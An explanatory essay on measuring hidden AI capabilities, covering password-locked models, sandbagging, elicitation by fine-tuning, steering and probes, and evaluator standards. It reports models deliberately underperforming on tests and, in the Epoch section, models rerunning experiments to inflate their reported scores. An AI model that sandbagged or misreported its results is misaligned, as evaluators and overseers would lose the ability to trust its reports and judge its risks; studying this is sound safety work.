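One way to tell them apart is to count how many examples the model needs. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, turn this into a measurement in bits. Just before the model trains on an example, they record how improbable it finds the right answer. An answer with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and one with probability 1/8 costs three. Their measure, the excess description length, adds up how much more each answer cost than an answer to a new question costs once training is over:

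$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i-L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on answer $i$ when it first appears in training, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss on new questions.

Suppose two models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and in both the loss per answer falls from 1 bit to 0.1 bits. In the first model it falls after four examples, so the loss above the final level totals $4\times0.9=3.6$ bits. In the second it falls after 500 examples, and the total is 450 bits. The two models perform equally well both before and after training, but the first probably had the ability already.

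A few bits can be enough because the model may only need to learn which of its abilities to use. Donoway and colleagues note that "What is 2 + 2?" has several correct answers, including "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2". One example can show the model which kind to give. *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to several families of models, found that a single example often unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. Teaching a new ability to the same level took orders of magnitude more information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counted trained weights instead of examples. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

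Learning a task from a small number of examples doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, since some new skills are simple enough to learn from a few. The model may also improve quickly at first only because it is learning the required answer format. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the answer itself and ignoring the words around it. Their measure depends on the training method, so a tester can't compare totals from two different methods.

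The best evidence that the measure works comes from experiments in which researchers changed what a model had already learned. Donoway and colleagues report that teaching a model a skill beforehand, such as multiplication, cut the information it needed in later training by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Later training that had looked like teaching without this earlier lesson then looked like revealing a skill the model already had.

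Another way is to train on one task and test on a different one. If a model gets better at algebra after training only on geometry, the geometry examples are unlikely to have taught it the algebra. A failure to improve is much weaker evidence, because the training may not carry over. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models that sandbag, meaning they deliberately do badly on tests. Training them to comply with requests they would normally refuse did not bring out the abilities they were hiding.

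A tester can also give the same training to a model known to lack the skill. If that model improves as much, the training is probably teaching the skill rather than revealing it. The comparison is only fair if the two models learn equally fast, so the ideal control is the same model without the relevant experience, as in the multiplication experiment.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how often tests miss a real ability. As positive controls, they trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

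They counted an ability as hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that gets the model to use it. Prompts that supply the ability, such as one containing a French–English dictionary for a translation task, didn't count.

The main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and without the password most of them imitated Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion. In the tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a single-letter answer gives the model less to learn from than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

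Their set-up includes a rough version of the control described above. Pythia-1B was still very bad at mathematics after training on the strong model's answers to 1,250 mathematics problems, a tenth of the total. A single demonstration recovered most of a locked model's ability, so that demonstration can hardly have taught the model mathematics from nothing. Pythia-1B is smaller and may learn more slowly, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

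The training also carried over to other problems. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics unlocked the other areas as well as a mixture did. Training often unlocked abilities behind a different password too, though on MMLU the results varied by subject. Training on a kind of problem that wasn't used in the locking was much less effective.

Fine-tuning recovered only part of the locked models' ability when the demonstrations were poor. Models trained on Llama-7B's answers, which were often wrong, ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their real level, no matter how many answers they trained on. This is a problem when testing a model that may be better than every available demonstrator. Greenblatt and colleagues say it weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

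Even training on correct demonstrations was not always enough. When the models had to explain mistakes in programs, training on reference explanations left a large gap, but training on the strong model's own explanations almost closed it. The reference explanations were probably too different from anything the locked model would write.

If nobody can supply good answers but a program can check them, the tester can use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the ones that pass more likely. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B and rarely produced a right answer for training to reinforce. So the method works poorly when the model has failed every time, which is when a tester most needs it.

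These results probably overstate how well fine-tuning would find an ability that nobody hid on purpose. In most of the tasks, the locked model learned to imitate good answers from a version of the same model specially trained on the task, so those answers may have been unusually easy for the locked model to learn. Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether a lock added late in training is easy to undo. In a small experiment, models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, though still not many.

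### Fine-tuning compared with prompts and steering

Greenblatt and colleagues warned that their models were a poor test of prompting because the team had not tried to keep other prompts from working. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with other methods on password-locked models and on models designed to be harder to unlock. They used few-shot prompts and prefilled answers, among others. In a prefilled answer, the tester writes the first words of the reply and the model continues. Another method, activation steering, changes the numbers passing through the network while it runs, without altering the prompt or the weights.

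On multiple-choice questions, prompts brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the harder models. A detection rate measured on multiple-choice questions is therefore weak evidence of how often the same prompts would miss an ability to write programs. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible and suggest that combining methods helps.

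Their verdict on steering did not last. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, steered the models in a different way. At each of a few layers, they found the direction $v$ (a vector of length 1) along which the network's internal state $h$ differs most clearly between good and bad answers. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount along this direction. Le and colleagues replaced whatever was there with the typical value for good answers, $t$:

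$$h \;\mapsto\; h-(h\cdot v)\,v+t\,v$$

In one small model, the value was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when the password unlocked it. As Le and colleagues raised the value from the locked level to the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low for more than half of the range, then rose steeply at around +31. Setting the value to zero, which is below that point, recovered only 26% of the hidden performance.

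The table shows how much performance the method recovered on multiple-choice questions, where 0% is the locked model's score without the password and 100% is its score with the password.

| Locked models | Hidden performance recovered |
|---|---|
| Eleven models locked by Le and colleagues | 94–101% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, locked by Hofstätter and colleagues | 99% |
| Mistral-7B before instruction training, locked by Hofstätter and colleagues | 94% |
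| Gemma-2-9B, locked by Hofstätter and colleagues | 44% |

Fine-tuning did about as well on all of the first eleven. If those were eleven independent trials, they would show with 95% confidence that fine-tuning finds at least 76% of such abilities, since $0.05^{1/11}=0.76$. A failure would then lower the probability that a model has the ability from 50% to 19% or less. But all eleven models had the same kind of lock, so they are weaker evidence than eleven independent trials, and the figure doesn't apply to abilities hidden in other ways.

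The new steering method relied on information that a tester looking for an unknown ability would lack. Le and colleagues took the value for good answers from runs in which the locked model had the password, whereas fine-tuning needs only good answers from any source. The exact password may not be essential, though. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) inserted the internal state that goes with a password into locked models and completely restored the ability. A wrong password of the same form worked just as well, and part of the right one restored some of the ability.

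The method in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) also needs a comparison between honest and deliberately poor answers. It works on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens, and finds the heads whose links to related heads weaken most when a prompt tells the model to do badly. In all four models tested, switching off these heads recovered more of the lost ability than switching off randomly chosen ones. Doing so lowered the accuracy of honest answers by at most 1.25 points.

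It is unclear how far these detection rates carry over to other hidden abilities. Le and colleagues found that the direction learned from school science questions also unlocked answers about hazardous biology and computer security. But the direction for password-locked models was almost unrelated to the one for models prompted to do badly, and neither worked on the other kind of model. Their method also worked on three models specialised in programming but was unreliable on a general one, and it failed on the harder kind of model from *The Elicitation Game*. The password experiment did restore the ability in models of that kind, so this failure, too, was specific to one method.

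### The same chess games in two layouts

A tester who fine-tunes a model still has to choose a prompt layout, because the training examples need one too. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) shows how much that choice can matter. The experiment measured how often OpenAI's chat model GPT-3.5 gave an illegal move when asked for the next move in a recorded game. Some prompts contained the game so far in one block, while others split it into a conversation in which the user and the model took turns to move.

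Before fine-tuning, the best prompt produced an illegal move about 5% of the time and the worst a little over 25%, excluding prompts that often produced something other than a chess move. The experimenters then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model with each prompt, keeping the training data the same. Among the copies given the game in one block, the differences due to wording largely disappeared. The copies trained on conversations still made more illegal moves than those given the game in one block.

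A comparison of the moves suggests why. The copies trained on one-block games mostly chose the same moves as one another. The copies trained on conversations matched those moves less often than the untrained model did when given the game in one block. So training on conversations did not seem to bring out the same way of playing as training on one-block games. The model whose chess had surprised Slatton, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, made illegal moves at most 0.25% of the time, and none of the fine-tuned copies was as reliable.

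A tester who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only on conversations might have reported the result as the best the model could do, but changing the layout would have proved the report wrong. If many people fine-tune a model in different ways, some may well choose a better layout than the tester did.

Fabien Roger, one of the researchers behind the password-locked models, objected that the post's original title, *fine tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, was too broad. The experiment might have used too little training, or OpenAI's fine-tuning service might adjust the model only lightly. GPT-3.5 had also probably read a huge number of chess games in exactly the one-block notation, which could make chess a special case. Roger proposed the narrower title that the post now has. Another reader added that determined fine-tuning may still bring out more than equally determined prompting. The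 experiment is compatible with that. It shows that a model may be capable of more than one fine-tuning run brings out, but it doesn't show how much more training would have closed the gap.

### Right answers that a model never gives

Researchers can also look for knowledge inside a model without changing its weights at all. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three downloadable models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions each, such as who wrote a certain book or which company made a certain vehicle. They collected 1,000 sampled answers to every question and added the right answer if it was missing. They then measured knowledge of a fact by how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones:

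$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

Some of the scores used only the model's outputs, such as the probability of the answer, or the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The other score came from a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal state whether an answer is right. The probe ranked answers better than any output score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, equivalent to a $K$ of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

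One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" only 0.012. The list had two right answers and four wrong ones, making eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by probability put the right one higher in three pairs, asking Gemma whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. The answer the probe ranked highest, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples.

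For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The share was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%. Luck is unlikely to explain this if the samples contained many different wrong answers. With 50 wrong answers, a random ranking would put the right one first only about 2% of the time.

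The probe also needed training, which could have taught it the facts instead of revealing what the model already knew. Gekhman and colleagues trained it on about 2,000 other questions and made sure that these did not give away the facts in the test. Learning who made one vehicle can't teach a classifier who made another, so the knowledge must have come from the model. But as in the multiple-choice tests of the reversal curse, the probe only had to recognise the right answer on a list, which is easier than recalling it.

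Gekhman and colleagues also used only one wording for each question, because sampling and marking so many answers took a lot of computation. The 1,000 failures show that sampling from a single prompt can miss a fact the model has stored, but another prompt might have produced some of these answers. Just asking the model whether an answer was true revealed more knowledge than the answers' probabilities did, in every model and for every type of question.

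## What evaluators require before calling a capability absent

A company has limited time to search for prompts before it releases a model, so evaluators judge whether anyone with certain skills, tools and money is likely to find one that works. They rarely try to show that no such prompt exists.

Let $D(b)$ be the chance that someone with resources $b$ gets the model to do the task reliably. The capability is absent at that level of resources if

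$$D(b)\le\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest chance that the evaluator will accept. The main standards don't use this notation, but they do describe whose resources matter. If an evaluator's search fails, it is good evidence about $D(b)$ only if the evaluator tried about as hard as those people would.

### Whose effort the search must match

The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, distinguishes malicious users by their skill at getting results from a model, their knowledge of the subject and their computing power. A search that is thorough by an amateur's standards may fall far short of what a well-funded group could do.

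METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems, wants testers to measure what a model could do after some further improvement, since people may later fine-tune it or give it better prompts and tools. METR (2024) presented its guidelines with an example protocol meant not to be overly conservative.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out how the company decides which safeguards a model needs. The company's testers aim to approximate everything that the adversary in their threat model could get out of the model. They test a version that rarely refuses, using its highest settings and the best available scaffolds (software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools).

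The European Union's standard is the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), written to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, though they may comply in other ways. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025), the European Commission can enforce the rules from August 2026. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods" (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025), and these methods must match both the abilities of potential misusers and the model's expected use.

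Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required its researchers to show that, with enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers, they couldn't get sufficiently useful results from a model. They had to assume that attackers might steal the weights, so they also had to test versions without safety training. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. The current version, 3.4 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026), relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which the company argues for its view of each risk. Outside reviewers assess the argument.

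| Standard | Whose effort | Methods | Allowance for what testers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Malicious users with different skills and resources | Prompts, tools, scaffolds, choosing among several answers, several copies of the model | Studies whether elicitation can forecast later abilities |
| METR | People who might improve the model later | Basic elicitation, then work on the failures that remain | Measures ability after some improvement |
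| Anthropic, version 2.2 (now replaced) | Realistic attackers | Scaffolds, fine-tuning, expert prompts | Forecasts gains before the next tests |
| OpenAI | The adversary in its threat model | Highest settings, best scaffolds, few refusals | Treats the result as a lower bound |
| EU Code | Potential misusers and expected users | More computing per answer, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning, prompts | Adds a safety margin |

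Whether an evaluator calls a capability absent can depend on which elicitation methods they try. On the programming task in *The Elicitation Game*, only fine-tuning revealed the hidden capability in the models that were harder to elicit. The AI Security Institute's published examples of elicitation don't include fine-tuning, so an evaluator who tried only those methods might have reported that the models couldn't program.

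### How much effort is enough

None of these standards sets a number of prompts or a sum of money after which a tester may stop. The EU Code comes closest, giving 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations. Outside testers sometimes get less time, as METR (2026) did when it had 10 business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for its September 2026 assessment. METR ran only a few tests of its own, so much of the evidence about what the model couldn't do came from Anthropic, which wanted to release the model. METR relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

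The AI Security Institute has its researchers fix egregious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly and try every prompting technique that could help. They also have to choose a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test material out of the data they use for tuning. They record negative results in shared records so that colleagues don't repeat the work. The Institute treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms, so two competent teams could stop at different points.

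METR's procedure gives a better idea of when to stop. After some basic elicitation, testers look at the remaining failures and try to fix them. They treat a failure as spurious if modest further work could probably remove it. Testers can misjudge this in either direction, and METR warns that they will overestimate a model if they excuse real failures as spurious.

Suppose a model solves 60 tasks out of 100, fails 15 through bad planning, and fails 25 because it writes its commands in the wrong format. It solved 60 of the 75 tasks on which its commands worked, so it would probably have solved about 20 of the other 25. That makes 80% a fairer estimate than the 85% a tester would report by counting all 25 as successes. Better still, the tester can fix the format and run those 25 tasks again.

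### Safety margins and how long a verdict lasts

Most of the standards allow for the fact that testers will probably miss something. The EU Code requires a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. Anthropic's version 2.2 let the company keep its ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the dangerous level. None of these documents specifies how large the margin should be in points on a test.

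The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as training with 5 to 20 times the computing power would have. Testers could use those figures to help set a safety margin. If they think they may have missed a technique worth a fivefold increase, they should ask whether a model trained with five times the computing power would still be safe. That requires knowing roughly how the dangerous ability grows with training. They could estimate this by testing smaller models, but the estimate would be wrong if the ability appeared suddenly.

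OpenAI's rule is stricter in one respect. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company as regarding any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Under that rule, a failed search can't establish a limit on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) still reports that none of the three models reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, though OpenAI treated all three as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk.

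A month later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. It didn't have to show that Astra had them, because when choosing safeguards it treated being unable to rule them out the same as finding them.

A verdict also goes out of date. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required new tests after six months' worth of progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Under the EU Code, companies must normally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the length of task AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs, is doubling about every 3.6 months, which means it roughly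 triples in six. This growth comes largely from new models, so it mostly affects claims about "current AI", while a verdict on one unchanged model holds until someone finds a better way to use that model.

### When the limit on resources doesn't hold

A claim that one person is unlikely to find a working method doesn't cover what many people will find. If each of 100 groups searches independently and has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

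$$1-0.99^{100}=63\%$$

If one group succeeds and publishes its method, the rest can copy it. An evaluator who assesses a typical attacker can therefore be right about almost every attacker and still be wrong about whether anyone will get the ability. The groups are unlikely to be fully independent, because many will try the same things, and this lowers the chance that at least one succeeds.

Public weights make the problem much worse. Anyone can then fine-tune the model, nobody can withdraw it, and the developer can't see what people are trying. People can keep searching for the ability for as long as they have copies, using methods invented after the test. A tester can't match the resources of the best-equipped group that will ever want the ability, because nobody knows yet what those resources will be. For such a model, a claim of absence needs an expiry date as well as a budget. The EU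 Code's inclusion of fine-tuning helps, but testers can only use the fine-tuning methods available at the time.

Methods also improve for models available only through a company's servers. OpenAI, for example, found that two settings tripled its score on a set of puzzle games. With these models, the company can monitor how people use them, add safeguards and test again.

A model's release can also provide evidence that it lacks a capability. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff that METR considered too small and too coarse, and Anthropic's summary of the results counted a missing answer as a negative one. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

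It agreed anyway, because by then it had run its own tests on the model and there were no public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. Thousands of people with an interest in automating one had, in effect, been looking for a way to do it. The lack of reports is evidence that the capability is absent, but it came too late to inform the release, and it is weaker for abilities that people would want to keep secret.

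### Epoch AI's attempt to have models invent a training method

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a negative result that shows how much a stated budget helps. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether a model can carry out a research project from start to finish. The models had to invent a technique for post-training, the training that follows a model's first and largest training stage. Epoch compared the models' results with SDPO, a recent method from human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

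Epoch gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, along with a strong existing method to improve on. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next. The experiments cost thousands of dollars.

Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique improved it slightly, apparently by copying older methods. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the changes the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%.

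Both models reported better results than that. They had repeatedly run almost the same training so that chance would sometimes produce a higher score, and their own records show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A tester who accepted the reported scores would have overestimated the models' progress, which is the opposite error to missing an ability because of a bad prompt.

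This part of the test best supports the conclusion that neither model invented a method comparable to SDPO with these tools and 3,000 hours of computing. It doesn't show what a large team of agents, such as the one OpenAI used for the cycle double cover proof, would achieve, or what either model would achieve with ten times the computing.

The comparison also held the models to a high standard. Epoch picked SDPO after it had succeeded, and most human projects don't succeed. If only one research project in 20 led to a gain of that size, a model exactly as good as human researchers would fail a single attempt 95% of the time. Giving a group of researchers the same starting point and budget would show how demanding the test is.

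Epoch can partly answer this, because some models already had the idea, so bad luck in choosing one can't explain their results. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and remembered details of it. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the paper. None of the three matched the original score. So the models had trouble carrying out the method as well as inventing one, much as the models in Apple's puzzle tests still failed when the prompt contained the solution method.

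Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D". A system that can't finish such a project can't do all of AI research alone, so the result supports the claim that these systems couldn't yet automate it. It is much weaker evidence of how far they were from doing so, since it covered one invention and few models.

Another test from the same month shows how much results depend on the task. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models a fixed research problem and had them design experiments, which a separate program then ran within a budget of 40 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt by a human expert on each of eight tasks. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the experts' level with less than half as much computing for its experiments (a factor of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Epoch's models had to both choose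 an approach and implement it. Neither result is enough to establish whether AI can do research.

### A safety judgement that rests on limited ability

A finding that a capability is absent matters most when other protections are doubtful. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, or pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do something harmful without anyone noticing. The limitations it lists include that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognize tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

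Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

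Some invented numbers show how a judgement like this works. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and a 1% chance that a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe without being stopped. The risk is

$$0.20\times0.01=0.2\%$$

If a later model is still 20% likely to be misaligned but is now 30% likely to have the capability, the risk is 6%. The earlier estimate was low only because the model was unlikely to have the capability, so the evaluator has to measure capability again for every new model.

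It is also the factor that elicitation is most likely to get wrong here, because a misaligned model may fail tests on purpose. Training can recover some deliberately hidden abilities, but not reliably enough for evaluators to ignore the problem.

Measuring the second factor is getting harder even for models that do try. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR couldn't set a limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on trends, some information from Anthropic and signs of weakness, such as poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended project. METR wrote that a more confident assessment would need more time,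 more tests and more information from the developer.

By November, METR had much wider access to Anthropic's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. That threshold is meant to be crossed before a model becomes dangerous, so if the models had crossed it without Anthropic concluding that they had, much of the safety margin was gone.

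### Cost, secrecy and the incentive to stop early

Developers object that thorough elicitation takes a lot of expert work, computing and time, and that a company with several models can't repeat all of it for each new version. According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI addresses this by running less demanding "Scalable Evaluations" often and more rigorous "Deep Dives" less often. This works if the scalable evaluations rarely miss the signs that would call for a deep dive, but an evaluation that uses a single prompt could miss them in every new version.

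Outsiders also struggle to tell how hard a company tried to elicit a capability. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers disclosed about elicitation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported varying the amount of compute in some tests, for example by loosening token limits or counting a success if any of five attempts worked. Details like these let a reader judge a negative result, because a score alone doesn't show whether evaluators searched seriously for a working prompt or tried a single careless one.

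Companies reply that full disclosure could help competitors or attackers. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said the confidential details might help rival companies move faster. It would also be bad to publish a prompt that brings out a dangerous ability. But a company can withhold the prompts and still disclose how many people searched, how long they searched, which methods they used, and how often they found abilities that were known to be there.

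METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a compromise. METR could reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they know where they are doing so. Other arrangements have given reviewers less freedom. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's (2026) post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions.

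The incentive to stop searching early is harder to deal with. A company that finds a dangerous ability may have to delay a release or pay for new safeguards, but if it stops searching before then, it can truthfully report that it found nothing. Outside testers reduce the problem, but they depend on the company for access and may want to be invited back.

The burden of proof strongly affects a company's incentive to test thoroughly. If a rule requires safeguards only when testers find the ability, a weak search helps the company avoid them. If it requires safeguards until testers can rule the ability out, a weak search leaves the safeguards in place, and the company has a reason to pay for a better one. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra followed the second kind of rule. One drawback is that a model without the ability may carry expensive restrictions while testers look for it. Somebody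 must also decide when the search has been good enough, and a company under pressure to release can still decide that too soon.
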